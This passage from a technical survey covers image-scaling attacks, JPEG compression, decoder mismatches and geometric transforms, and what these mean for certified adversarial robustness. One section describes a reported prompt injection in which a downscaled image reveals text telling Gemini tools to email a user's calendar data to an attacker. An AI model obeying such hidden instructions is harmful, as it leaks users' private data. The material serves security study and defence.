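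Opinions differ on how serious the threat was. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and only some platforms were vulnerable by default. Quiring and colleagues' results for Pillow support the claim about platforms. Attacks that hide a picture are easy to detect and defeat, but later attacks hide something less conspicuous.

### What the attacks refute

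Suppose a verifier has proved that a network classifies every input within an L∞ distance of 2/255 of the resized sheep photograph as "sheep". Resizing the attack image produces a wolf, and many of its pixel values differ from those of the resized sheep by 50 or 100 levels, so it lies far outside the ball and the certificate does not cover it. "Wolf" is even the correct label for this input. Quiring and colleagues therefore note that the attacks would work on a network that was fully robust against adversarial examples, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point.

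Whether containment fails depends on the set A of raw inputs that the system should withstand. If A contains only photographs in which no value changes by more than two levels, the attack image is not in A. Given the enlargement factor, changes that small cannot move any network input value by more than 3.78 levels, even with bicubic resizing. If A should contain every alteration that a person would overlook, the attack image is in A and containment fails.

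Enlarging the ball does not help. Suppose the hidden picture differs from the resized original by an RMS of 100 levels. With nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker has to change the photograph by an RMS of only 25 levels, all of it on one pixel in 16. On the 0-to-1 scale, the network input moves by a Euclidean distance of 100/255 × √150,528, or about 152, which is roughly a thousand times the radius of 0.141 that Murray uses for the smaller CIFAR-10 images. A ball that large would include unrelated photographs, which no useful classifier would all give the same label.

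A certificate's ball limits how much the pixel values change, but whether a person notices a change also depends on where it is. A resizer that ignores most pixels lets an attacker put large changes where they are hard to see. The ball therefore does not contain every change that a person would miss, although certificates are commonly read that way.

Certifying each upload as it arrives does not reveal the attack either. The verifier starts from the resizer's output, which shows a wolf, and may well prove that every nearby input is also classified as a wolf. This certificate would be valid, but its ball would be centred on an image the user never saw.

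A resizer that resists scaling attacks and a certificate address different problems. Area averaging makes it hard to hide a second picture in an image, but shifting every pixel of the source by two levels still shifts every pixel of the resized image by two levels. Ordinary adversarial perturbations can therefore survive resizing, and a certificate is needed to rule them out.

### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

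Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combine the two weaknesses by using the resizer to hide an adversarial perturbation. The small image still looks like the original, but the classifier misclassifies it. They study decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label and learns about the classifier by adding random noise to the image and watching when the label changes. Noise added to the large image mostly falls on pixels with little influence, so they draw noise at the small size and project it back onto the pixels of the large image that produce it. With the same number of queries, the attacks then needed smaller perturbations, including against a commercial image-analysis service.

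Four of the five defences tested still left the attacker with an advantage over attacking the classifier alone. Three of the four are detectors, including one that shrinks and re-enlarges an upload to reveal a hidden picture. Such a test has much less to detect when the attacker hides a perturbation instead of a second picture.

Quiring and colleagues' median filter slows a standard attack because a median ignores outliers. In the list 1, 2, 3, raising the 2 raises the median until it reaches 3, and raising it further has no effect. The attack's search then keeps adding perturbation without making progress. Gao and colleagues avoid this by computing the search direction as if the filter were a trimmed, weighted average.

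A certificate for the network input restricts this attack because the hidden perturbation must be large enough to leave the certified ball after resizing. If resizing has an L2 factor of 0.25, the change to the photograph must be at least four times the certified radius, whereas with nearest neighbour it only has to exceed the radius.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much ignoring preprocessing weakens an attack. A standard decision-based attack on an ImageNet classifier needed an average L2 change of 3.7 without preprocessing and 28.5 when a step such as resizing or compression came before the classifier. More iterations and better tuning did not eliminate the difference.

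Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024×1024 to 224×224 keeps about one pixel in 21, so a change spread evenly over the photograph keeps only 1/4.57 of its Euclidean length. The measured distances rose by almost exactly this factor, from 4.6 to 21.2 for one attack and from 3.6 to 16.5 for another. The classifier was no harder to fool, because most of the change each attack made was to pixels that the resizer discards.

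The paper's remedy is for the attacker to shrink the photograph first and submit images of exactly the size the network expects, which pass through the resizer unchanged. Once this search finds an adversarial small image z, the smallest change in L2 norm to the photograph x that produces z is M⁺(z − Mx), where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. For the four resizers in the table, M⁺ is the transpose of M divided by the square of the L2 factor. With nearest neighbour, this applies the change in each pixel of the small image to the one photograph pixel that the resizer reads for it.

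Cropping is simpler, since the attacker can leave the discarded border alone. When the system cropped 256×256 images to 224×224, attacks that ignored the crop needed changes 8 to 16 percent larger. Rounding to 8 bits produces discrete outputs, so it needs a different method, in which the attack favours directions that survive the rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues report that, with these adjustments, their attacks are as effective as attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker can usually identify the preprocessing in a few hundred queries. A team that tests its full system with standard attacks may therefore measure a large safety margin that disappears once an attacker identifies the resizer.

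### Hidden instructions in production systems

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a new form of the attack, against systems that combine language models with image input, in which the hidden content is a written instruction. Trail of Bits, a security company, uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool. Downscaling revealed text telling the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The model did so through Zapier, a service that connects applications, because the default configuration approved such actions automatically.

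The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-resolution picture, so the user could not see what the model received. The company submitted test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to identify each system's resizer. Its attack on bicubic resizing adjusts the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture. When the image shrinks, those parts turn red and the text appears in black.

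These demonstrations don't include success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) automates the search for such images and reports success in 87 to 91 percent of attacks, using an average of 12.5 to 15.8 queries per attack. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) suggests a narrower threat. It creates images whose instructions cannot be recovered at 512×512 pixels but become readable after strong downsampling. Across 300 cases and four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75 percent. It fell to 17.68 percent when the images shrank only to 128×128, and to 6.85 percent at 224×224. The two papers study different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other.

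Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable resizer. It recommends limiting upload dimensions and not downscaling, or else showing users the image that the model receives. Without resizing, M is the identity matrix and both enlargement factors are 1. An attacker can then no longer use pixels that the system ignores to hide a picture, because every pixel the user sees also reaches the network.

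## JPEG compression and decoders that disagree

A resizer is a linear map, so a small change to the photograph can only cause a proportionally small change in the network input. JPEG compression rounds values partway through its calculation, so its output may not change in proportion to its input. If a service compresses uploads before it classifies them, the rounding can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. Even without an attacker, different programs decode the same JPEG file into slightly different arrays, so the certified ball may surround an array that the deployed network never receives.

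### Into the file and out again

The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at lower resolution. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform expresses a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, one of them flat and the rest cosine waves of various frequencies. The weights are the block's coefficients. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, gives the formula that turns coefficients F back into pixel values f. For 8×8 blocks it is

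f(m,n) = Σ α(k) α(l) F(k,l) cos((2m+1)kπ/16) cos((2n+1)lπ/16),

where k and l run from 0 to 7, α(0) = √(1/8) and every other α is 1/2. With this scaling the transform preserves Euclidean length, so the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 pixel values. The coefficient of the flat pattern, F(0,0), is eight times the block's average.

The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) say in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* that most of the compression happens here. The rounding suppresses high frequencies more than low ones because high frequencies matter less to human perception. The decoder multiplies each stored number by its step size, applies the formula above and adds 128. It then restores the colour channels to full size, converts the result to red, green and blue, and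 rounds to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### Why JPEG has no enlargement factor

If the step size for F(0,0) is 16, a grey block with 63 pixels of value 129 and one of value 128 decodes to 128 at every pixel. After the encoder subtracts 128, the values add up to 63, so F(0,0) is 63/8 = 7.875. Dividing by 16 gives 0.49, which rounds to 0. The other coefficients are no larger than 1/4 in magnitude and also round to 0.

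If the odd pixel is raised to 129, F(0,0) becomes 8, the division gives exactly 0.5, and an encoder that rounds halves up stores a 1. The decoder turns this into a coefficient of 16, which adds two levels to every pixel, so the whole block decodes to 130. A one-level change in one pixel has shifted all 64 decoded pixels by two levels, and the L2 norm of the change has grown from 1 to √(64 × 2²) = 16.

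A smaller change can trigger an equally large jump. If pixels could have fractional values, raising the odd pixel from 128.999 to 129 would also shift the block by two levels, a 16,000-fold enlargement, and no finite factor would cover every case. Whole-number pixels rule out changes that small, but the enlargement can still exceed 16-fold because one pixel contributes to all 64 coefficients, and several of them may lie close to a rounding boundary.

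### A bound with a fixed extra term

A different kind of bound does hold. Let J(x) be the image after compression and decoding, before the decoder rounds the pixels, and let q be the list of step sizes, with one entry for every coefficient in the image. Rounding moves each coefficient by at most half a step. Since the transform preserves length, J(x) lies within ‖q‖/2 of x. The same is true of any other image y, so

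‖J(x) − J(y)‖ ≤ ‖J(x) − x‖ + ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − J(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖q‖.

Compression can therefore increase the L2 distance between two images by at most the L2 norm of the step sizes. Pixel rounding can add up to one level per entry, which is an L2 distance of up to √n levels for n entries. The derivation applies to a grey image or a single channel. For colour images, the conversion to red, green and blue changes distances by a further fixed factor.

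The extra term is large compared with the usual certified radii. Even JPEG's highest quality setting, 100, loses information because it rounds the coefficients to whole numbers (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021, *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*). That corresponds to a step size of 1 for every coefficient. For a CIFAR-10 image treated as three separate grey channels, the extra term ‖q‖ is then √3072, or 55.4 levels, which exceeds Murray's certified radius of 35.955 levels for CIFAR-10. With a step size of 16 for every coefficient, the term is 887 levels.

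JPEG compression can also increase the L∞ distance between two images. When all step sizes are equal, the cosine formula limits the extra change in any one pixel to about seven steps. At quality 100, two images that differ by at most two levels could therefore differ by nine after compression, before pixel rounding. Real images will rarely come close to these limits, because nearly every coefficient would have to cross a rounding boundary in the least favourable direction, but a containment proof based only on the step sizes has to allow for them.

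### Attackers before and after the encoder

This bound applies when an attacker's altered image still has to pass through the encoder, for example because the service accepts lossless uploads and compresses them itself. An attacker who uploads a finished JPEG file chooses the stored numbers directly, and the service only decodes them. Apart from the final rounding and clipping, decoding consists of multiplications and additions, so it does have an enlargement factor. In the example above, raising the stored number for F(0,0) by one always raises the block by two levels.

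For uploaded JPEG files, a team can define the set A by the decoded arrays, such as every file that decodes to within two levels of the original photograph. The containment argument then has to account for only the resizer's enlargement factor and the later rounding, not the encoder's rounding. The file format does little to restrict this attacker, who also chooses the quantization step sizes. With steps of 1, a file can reproduce any grey image with an RMS error of at most half a level before pixel rounding.

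### Compression as a defence

Early researchers hoped that compression would remove adversarial perturbations, since JPEG discards detail that people don't notice. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the attacked images at quality 75. The classifier was right on 58 percent of the unaltered images.

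| Change to each pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any noise of similar size would work as well as JPEG. They shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made to the one-level attack images and added them back at random positions. Accuracy fell to 7 percent, so the benefit depended on where JPEG made its changes. They still called compression "far from a solution", because even the ten-level perturbations were barely visible.

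Das and colleagues were more optimistic. On CIFAR-10, even compression at quality 100 reduced the success of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification. Stronger compression helped up to a point, after which its artefacts caused classification errors. Retraining the network on compressed images reduced these errors.

Both groups computed their attacks against the classifier alone and compressed the images afterwards. The encoder's rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so its true gradient gives no direction for an attack, but an attacker who expects compression can substitute a smooth approximation or compute the gradient as if there were no compression. Some changes also pass through the encoder intact. Raising all 64 pixels of the example block by two levels adds exactly one step to F(0,0), and the decoded block rises by the same two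 levels. Later evaluations showed that attackers could get around many defences of this type.

### Attacks on an image that is already compressed

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression can also help the attacker. They compress an image and then perturb it. They change the decoded pixels, not the stored coefficients, although they describe this as an attack in the compressed representation. The attacker therefore needs to access the array after decoding or submit the perturbed image in a lossless format.

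In their CIFAR-100 test with a ResNet-18 classifier, compressing images after the attack raised accuracy from 23.38 to 45.86 percent, while compressing them before it lowered accuracy to 8.46 percent. They attribute the drop to compression reducing the classifier's margin, so that a smaller perturbation can change the class. To check this, they sampled a plane of nearby images around each of 100 correctly classified images. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the average margin and the share of the plane classified correctly both shrank.

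The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's perturbation budgets are supposed to be identical, but its default settings give the fast gradient sign method a budget of 0.01 without compression and 0.02 with it. In a comparison at matched budgets, compressing first lowered accuracy from 42.1 to 38.2 percent at 0.02 and from 4.5 to 3.8 percent at 0.08. In another comparison, a stronger iterative attack worked better without compression, reducing accuracy to 0.01 percent, compared with 4.73 percent with compression. The effect was clearer on six networks trained to resist attacks, where compressing first lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 to 8.8 percentage points.

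The paper's theoretical argument does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that compression has a local Lipschitz constant, which JPEG lacks at every rounding boundary. A Lipschitz argument also gives a radius within which the class cannot change, but Evans and colleagues state the result as an upper limit on that radius.

The lower margin matters for certificates. A verifier that starts from the decoded image accounts for the reduction because it computes the margin there. A certificate computed around the uncompressed photograph may have a larger radius, but it is centred on a different image from the one the deployed model receives.

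### One file, several arrays

Decoders can disagree because some use a fast version of the inverse cosine transform, because they round at different points, and because they convert colours differently. *SysNoise* gives two common formulas for converting brightness and colour values to red, green and blue, one with decimal coefficients and one that approximates them with integers. For a brightness of 116 and a red-difference value of 108, the decimal formula gives a red value of 84.52, which rounds to 85, while the integer formula gives 84.

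Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, isolated the effect of phones' image decoders by running one classifier on five phone models with the same JPEG files. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but differed from the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones, and checksums showed that the decoded images differed too. For 0.64 percent of the images, a share they call the instability, at least one phone was right and at least one was wrong. With PNG files, which are lossless, the instability was zero.

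Larger changes to the processing had much larger effects. Cidon and colleagues processed raw photographs from two phones in different ways before classifying them.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Software that converted the raw photograph | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |

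Most of the disagreement doesn't show up in accuracy, because images that become misclassified offset others that become correctly classified. A certificate applies to a single image, so instability is the more relevant measure. In the paper's five-phone camera test, the unstable photographs mostly had low confidence, which suggests that many would have small certified radii or none. But some had high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

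*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested pre-trained ImageNet classifiers with several decoding libraries. Accuracy differed by at most 0.04 percentage points among Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, but was 0.7 to 2 points higher with NVIDIA's DALI. In *SysNoise*, classifiers trained with DALI lost 0.1 to 2 points when tested with other decoders. The two papers share some data, so they aren't independent evidence, and the DALI gap may partly reflect a difference in resizing. The other three libraries can also give different results. A ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained on images decoded with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images.

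Changing the resizer usually lowers accuracy more. Across the classifiers in *SysNoise*, the drop was between 0.2 and 4 points on average, and 9.3 points in the worst case, a tiny network for microcontrollers. Parmar and colleagues measured the change in pixel values when they shrank photographs of faces from 1024×1024 to 299×299. Pillow's bilinear resizer differed from its bicubic resizer by an RMS of about 1.3 levels. The bilinear resizers in PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose kernels have a fixed width, differed from Pillow's bicubic resizer by about 3.3 levels.

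Teams may switch JPEG decoders for speed, which *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compares across 12 decoders. Switching after certification may unintentionally change the network input.

### When the centre moves

Suppose a certificate covers a ball of radius ε around the array c, but the deployed software turns the same file into the array c′, at distance d from c. Any input x within ε − d of c′ satisfies

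‖x − c‖ ≤ ‖x − c′‖ + ‖c′ − c‖ ≤ (ε − d) + d = ε.

If the deployed array is at distance d from the certified array, and d is at most the certified radius ε, the deployed array lies in the certified ball. The certificate then still covers a ball of radius ε − d around the deployed array, provided that all distances use the same norm and scale. If d exceeds ε, the certificate does not cover the deployed array, although the network may still classify it correctly.

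One level is a reasonable example of the largest pixel difference between two decoders. Wang and colleagues give that figure for implementations generally, but it cannot hold for resizers in general, since on their own 6×6 test pattern Pillow's nearest-neighbour result was entirely black and OpenCV's entirely white. If the network receives the decoded pixels without resizing, an L∞ certificate of radius 2/255 still covers further changes of up to one level around the deployed array. If the pixels first pass through a bicubic resizer that can enlarge differences by a factor of 1.89, the decoders' disagreement can grow to 1.89 levels, which leaves a margin of only 0.11 levels.

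For L2, the number of affected values matters. Murray's CIFAR-10 radius of 35.955 levels shrinks to 15.955 if 400 values differ by one level, because d is √400 = 20. If 1,293 of the 3,072 values differ by one level, no certified radius remains. Parmar and colleagues measured far larger differences from resizing. An RMS difference of 3.3 levels at 299×299 pixels is a Euclidean distance of about 6.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a certificate with a smaller radius would not cover the deployed array.

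Measuring d for the original file is enough to locate the new ball, but the team also has to show that the deployed decoder and resizer turn altered files into arrays within ε − d of c′. It can avoid losing radius by saving the array that the deployed software produces from the original file and certifying a ball around that. An application that runs on many phones may produce several such arrays for one file. The team can then certify a ball around each of them, or certify a ball around one and subtract the largest distance to any of the others from its radius.

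## Verification that includes the preprocessing

A certificate for a ball around the network input guarantees robustness to changes in the file only once the preprocessing is accounted for. Sometimes a short calculation is enough. Otherwise, the analysis can include the preprocessing in the function it examines, either as extra layers for a verifier or as part of the base classifier in randomized smoothing.

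### Working the radius back to the file

If preprocessing enlarges distances by at most a factor K, a certificate of radius ε at the network input guarantees robustness within radius ε/K in the original file. Bicubic resizing from 896×896 to 224×224 enlarges L∞ distances by at most a factor of 1.89, so a certificate of two levels covers changes of up to 2/1.89, or about 1.06 levels, in the photograph. Because pixel values are whole numbers, this allows each value to change by at most one level.

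Rounding after the resizer needs a separate argument. A one-level change to the photograph moves each resized value by at most 1.89 levels, and rounding can add one more level of difference. The rounded values therefore differ by at most 2.89 levels, and because they are whole numbers, by at most two. Clipping at black and white cannot increase this difference. The certificate therefore covers every photograph within one level of the original if its radius is slightly above 2/255, to allow for floating-point errors in the scaling.

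The result depends on where the program rounds. Suppose the resizer works along one axis at a time and also rounds to whole levels between the two passes. Each pass can amplify a change by a factor of up to 1.375. The first pass turns a one-level change into at most 1.375 levels, which rounding can raise to two. The second turns two levels into at most 2.75, which rounding can raise to three. Guaranteeing the same robustness to one-level changes in the file then requires a certificate that covers changes of up to three levels.

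Rounding also affects L2 radii. Averaging blocks of sixteen pixels has an L2 factor of 0.25, so without rounding, a certificate of radius r at the network input gives a radius of 4r at the file. With rounding, changing one pixel by one level can move the block's average across a rounding boundary and change the output by a whole level. This raises the factor for whole-number images to 1 and reduces the radius at the file to r. The factor cannot exceed 1, because moving a rounded average by k ≥ 2 levels takes a change of length at least 4(k − 1) in the block, which is more than k.

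This method needs no extra verifier run, and the same factor applies to every photograph of the same dimensions. It fails if the service compresses uploads itself, because JPEG encoding has no finite enlargement factor. In the 896-to-224 example, each output pixel is computed from its own block of the photograph, so an attacker can push every output value to its limit independently, and the L∞ calculation is exact before rounding and clipping. The method is conservative when neighbouring outputs share source pixels, as with anti-aliased resizers, because the certified ball then includes combinations of values that no altered photograph produces.

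### Preprocessing as extra layers

A verifier can exclude those combinations if it treats the preprocessing as the first layers of the network and places the ball around the photograph. The usual steps have simple forms, where v is a value in levels:

| Step | Form inside the verifier |
|---|---|
| Resizing | A linear layer with the resizer's weights M |
| Clipping to 0–255 | ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 255) |
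| Rounding, exact | A whole number n with v − ½ ≤ n ≤ v + ½ |
| Rounding, relaxed | v + e, where e is any real number from −½ to ½ |
| Normalization | (v/255 − mean)/standard deviation |

The exact form of rounding allows both neighbours at a tie, which is safe because it only adds possible inputs. The relaxed form drops the requirement that the result be a whole number. Interval bound propagation can still use that requirement, because rounding never reverses the order of two values, so the verifier can round both ends of the interval. A resized value of 100.4 that can move by up to 1.89 levels lies between 98.51 and 102.29, so after rounding it lies between 99 and 102. Linear bounds retain the dependence on the photograph, but they need the extra half level on either side.

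Resizing, clipping and normalization consist of linear operations and ReLUs, so any verifier for convolutional ReLU networks can handle them in principle. Exact rounding requires a mixed-integer formulation like MIPVerify's, which already uses integer variables for the ReLUs. For the relaxed form, a user can declare each rounding error as an additional input limited to half a level, so the verifier doesn't need to support rounding.

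Some tools also accept custom layers. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) added image rotation, scaling, shearing and translation to auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library, as a custom first layer in front of an unmodified network. Nobody appears to have published a test of a verifier on a deployed resizer together with its rounding, so it is unknown how much precision is lost in practice.

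For the 896×896 photograph, the verifier's input grows from 150,528 to 2,408,448 values, and rounding adds 150,528 integer variables. Bound propagation can handle another linear layer with fairly little extra computation, but a complete verifier cannot realistically branch on that many integer variables, since CIFAR-10 networks are already near the practical limit. Clipping adds little difficulty, because an average of pixel values can't leave the range from 0 to 255, and bicubic resizing overshoots only near strong edges. JPEG encoding can also be modeled, with one rounding error per coefficient, but each error can be as large as half a quantization step. With a step of 16, the verifier would have to prove that the decision holds when each coefficient is off by up to 8 in either direction.

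Exact reasoning is easier when the property concerns only the preprocessing. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of different images that a vision-language model's preprocessing turns into identical arrays, and certifies the match. Any deterministic network that follows this preprocessing must therefore give the same output for both images. All 24 attempts succeeded on four pipelines with a single fixed-point resize at a suitable whole-number ratio.

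Photographs were harder, because the added pattern has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255 and none of the 200 benchmark images had a native size that gave a whole-number ratio. A solid band across the image produced no certified pairs. Padding the images to a suitable size produced 13, of which 5 had legible marks. The procedure doesn't handle floating-point resizing or pipelines that cut an image into tiles.

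### Rotations and interpolation

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change pixel values near edges by 100 levels or more, so no useful ball around the original contains the rotated image. But a verifier can use the fact that a rotation has only one parameter, the angle. To compute a pixel in the rotated image, the program traces its position back to the original, where it usually falls between pixels, and interpolates from the four nearest ones. As the angle varies, each pixel's value follows a curve.

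Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose each curve between two straight lines. Their tool, DeepG, samples some angles and fits the best line that stays below the curve at those samples. The line may still cross the curve between samples, so DeepG computes a limit on how steeply the gap can change, uses it to bound the largest violation, and lowers the line by that bound. It constructs the upper line the same way and passes both lines to an ordinary verifier as a constraint on the pixel.

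In the paper's example, a pixel of a handwritten digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The fitted lower line is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The search finds a possible violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so the line is lowered by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The lowered line never exceeds the pixel's value at any angle between 0 and π/4, including angles that DeepG did not sample.

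Treating the whole transformation as one function gives much tighter bounds than propagating intervals through each sine, product and sum. DeepG certified 87.8 percent of correctly classified MNIST images for rotations of up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1 percent using intervals. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, it certified 77 percent, while intervals certified none. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, a verifier using DeepG's constraints certified 91.1 percent of correctly classified images for rotations of up to 2° either way. Verification took 528 seconds per image on that network, while generating the constraints for the large networks took about 25 seconds.

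DeepG treats the interpolated values as real numbers. If a program rounds the rotated image to 8 bits before classification, a pixel can fall outside DeepG's linear bounds by half a level, or 0.002. Widening both bounds by that amount would account for the rounding. The bounds were 0.010 apart on average in a test that certified 96.5 percent of the images, so the correction is not negligible, but most of those images would probably still be certified.

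Cohen and colleagues' tool, Super-DeepG, computes equivalent lines without an optimization solver. They prove that the best line always touches at least one sample, so the tool can try each sample and calculate the best slope directly. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for violations with a fixed grid of angles. Both changes suit graphics processors, which can process all pixels at once.

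The table covers all test images, including misclassified ones. It also includes the smoothing method from *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020), whose certificates hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Method | Rotations | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, rerun by Cohen and colleagues | MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 211 |
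| Super-DeepG | MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 0.40 |
| Fischer and colleagues | MNIST, ±30° | 85% | 22 |
| DeepG, rerun by Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% | 1.9 |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 28% | 90 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet, ±5° | 18% | 3.7 |
| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet, ±30° | 6% | 100 |

Super-DeepG's speed-up over DeepG comes partly from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. The smoothing and deterministic rows also use different networks. The certification rate depends heavily on how finely the user divides the range of angles, because a shorter piece of a curve is closer to a straight line. Super-DeepG's rate on MNIST fell from 98 to 86 percent when the pieces were 6° instead of 1°.

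At that coarser setting, a competing method that uses several line segments per bound did better, at 91 percent. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduced this method. The method relies on a mixed-integer solver, however, which limits the size of network it can handle. Cohen and colleagues also tested FGV, a fast interval-based verifier. FGV matched Super-DeepG on networks trained for interval analysis, but on the CIFAR-10 network in the table it never exceeded 23 percent, however finely they divided the angles.

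Fischer and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the rotation angle. Their classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote. The usual proof would apply if rotating by 10° and then by 5° gave the same image as rotating by 15°, but interpolation blurs the image at each step and 8-bit storage rounds it. They therefore bound the Euclidean distance between the two images by a number E that accounts for both effects. Each vote comes from an inner classifier made robust with ordinary pixel noise to changes of length up to E. The bound was 0.45 for MNIST and 0.55 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

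On ImageNet, finding the worst angle for every image took too much computation, so they tried ten random angles for each. As they acknowledge, the ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. The 6 percent in the table uses an E of 1.35, which they estimate is large enough for 99 percent of images. With an E of 0.95, the certified share rises to 12 percent, but the bound holds for only 75 percent of images. A vote on one image takes 50 rotated copies with 2,500 noisy versions each, or 125,000 evaluations of the network.

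Interpolation also causes a problem when the uploaded image may already be rotated. With an ordinary ball, a certificate around the altered image also covers the original if the radius is large enough. But rotating an altered image back doesn't restore the original exactly, so a proof about further rotations may not cover it. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper limits on the value each pixel could have had in the original. For 81 percent of MNIST images that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, they could prove that the rotated image and its unseen original receive the same class. DeepG-style certificates don't offer this guarantee because they start from a known, unrotated image.

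*TSS* (2020) instead covers the set of transformed images with many L2 balls and certifies each by smoothing, according to Fischer and colleagues. If every rotated version of an image lies in one of the balls, and all the certificates agree on the class, the class is the same at every angle. *TSS* reports large improvements on earlier results. *GSmooth* (2022) argues that both smoothing methods work only for transformations with convenient mathematical properties, such as rotation and translation, and not for most complex ones.

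For nearest-neighbour interpolation, the exhaustive method in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* avoids these approximations. Fischer and colleagues report that it takes 714 seconds per ImageNet image for rotations of up to 2°. With bilinear interpolation, there are too many distinct images to enumerate.

### Noise on the raw image

Randomized smoothing can also certify predictions against ordinary pixel changes to the raw image, with the preprocessing included in the certificate. The system adds Gaussian noise to the decoded photograph, runs the full preprocessing and the network on each noisy copy, and takes a vote among the predicted classes. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and q is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, the vote stays the same for every photograph within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(q) of the original, where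 Φ⁻¹ is the inverse standard normal distribution function.

The proof behind randomized smoothing doesn't use anything about how the classifier works. When an attacker moves the photograph, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it, and the two distributions overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. The overlap limits how much the probability of any fixed set of images can change, including the set that receives the winning class. This limit holds whether the set comes from a smooth network or from a network behind a resizer and a JPEG encoder. As *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) notes, smoothing makes no assumptions about the base classifier, although rounding in the noise can invalidate the certificate.

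Fischer and colleagues rely on the same freedom when they darken the edges of rotated images and blur the images before classification. They note that such steps leave the guarantee intact if the system applies them consistently. Steps before the noise remain outside the guarantee. For example, they resize ImageNet pictures to 512 pixels on the short side before rotating them, so their certificates cover rotations of the resized picture. Likewise, a service can't usefully add Gaussian noise to the bytes of a JPEG file. It has to decode the file first, so its certificate covers changes to the decoded array.

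Covering the same change in every entry takes a larger radius as the resolution rises. A one-level change in all 2,408,448 entries of the 896×896 photograph has a length of 6.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 1.52 for a 224×224 image. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9 percent confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. Covering that change to the photograph therefore requires a σ of at least 1.90, nearly twice the distance from black to white.

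Resizing can average away some of this noise before it reaches the network. For the four resizers considered earlier, the noise at the network input equals σ times the L2 factor, which is 1.90 for nearest neighbour, 1.37 for bicubic, 0.95 for bilinear and 0.48 for area averaging. Fischer and colleagues used pixel noise of about 0.5 on ImageNet, so the 0.48 from area averaging is within the range that researchers have used. It is also the noise needed to certify a one-level change directly at the 224×224 input, so with area averaging, certifying at the higher resolution adds no noise at the network input. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the noise would leave the network almost nothing to recognize.

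This calculation assumes that the resizer accepts noisy values below black and above white. If the program first clips them to the 8-bit range, about four in five values in a mid-grey area become 0 or 255 at σ = 1.90. The certificate is still valid, but the network receives a much poorer image and the vote is less likely to be decisive. *GSmooth* cites earlier work that found a similar problem with L∞ guarantees from smoothing in high dimensions.

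High resolution also takes more computing time. Ten thousand copies of the photograph require 24 billion random numbers, sixteen times as many as at 224×224, and every copy goes through all the preprocessing. The deployed system has to hold a vote for every image it classifies.

### Models of the camera

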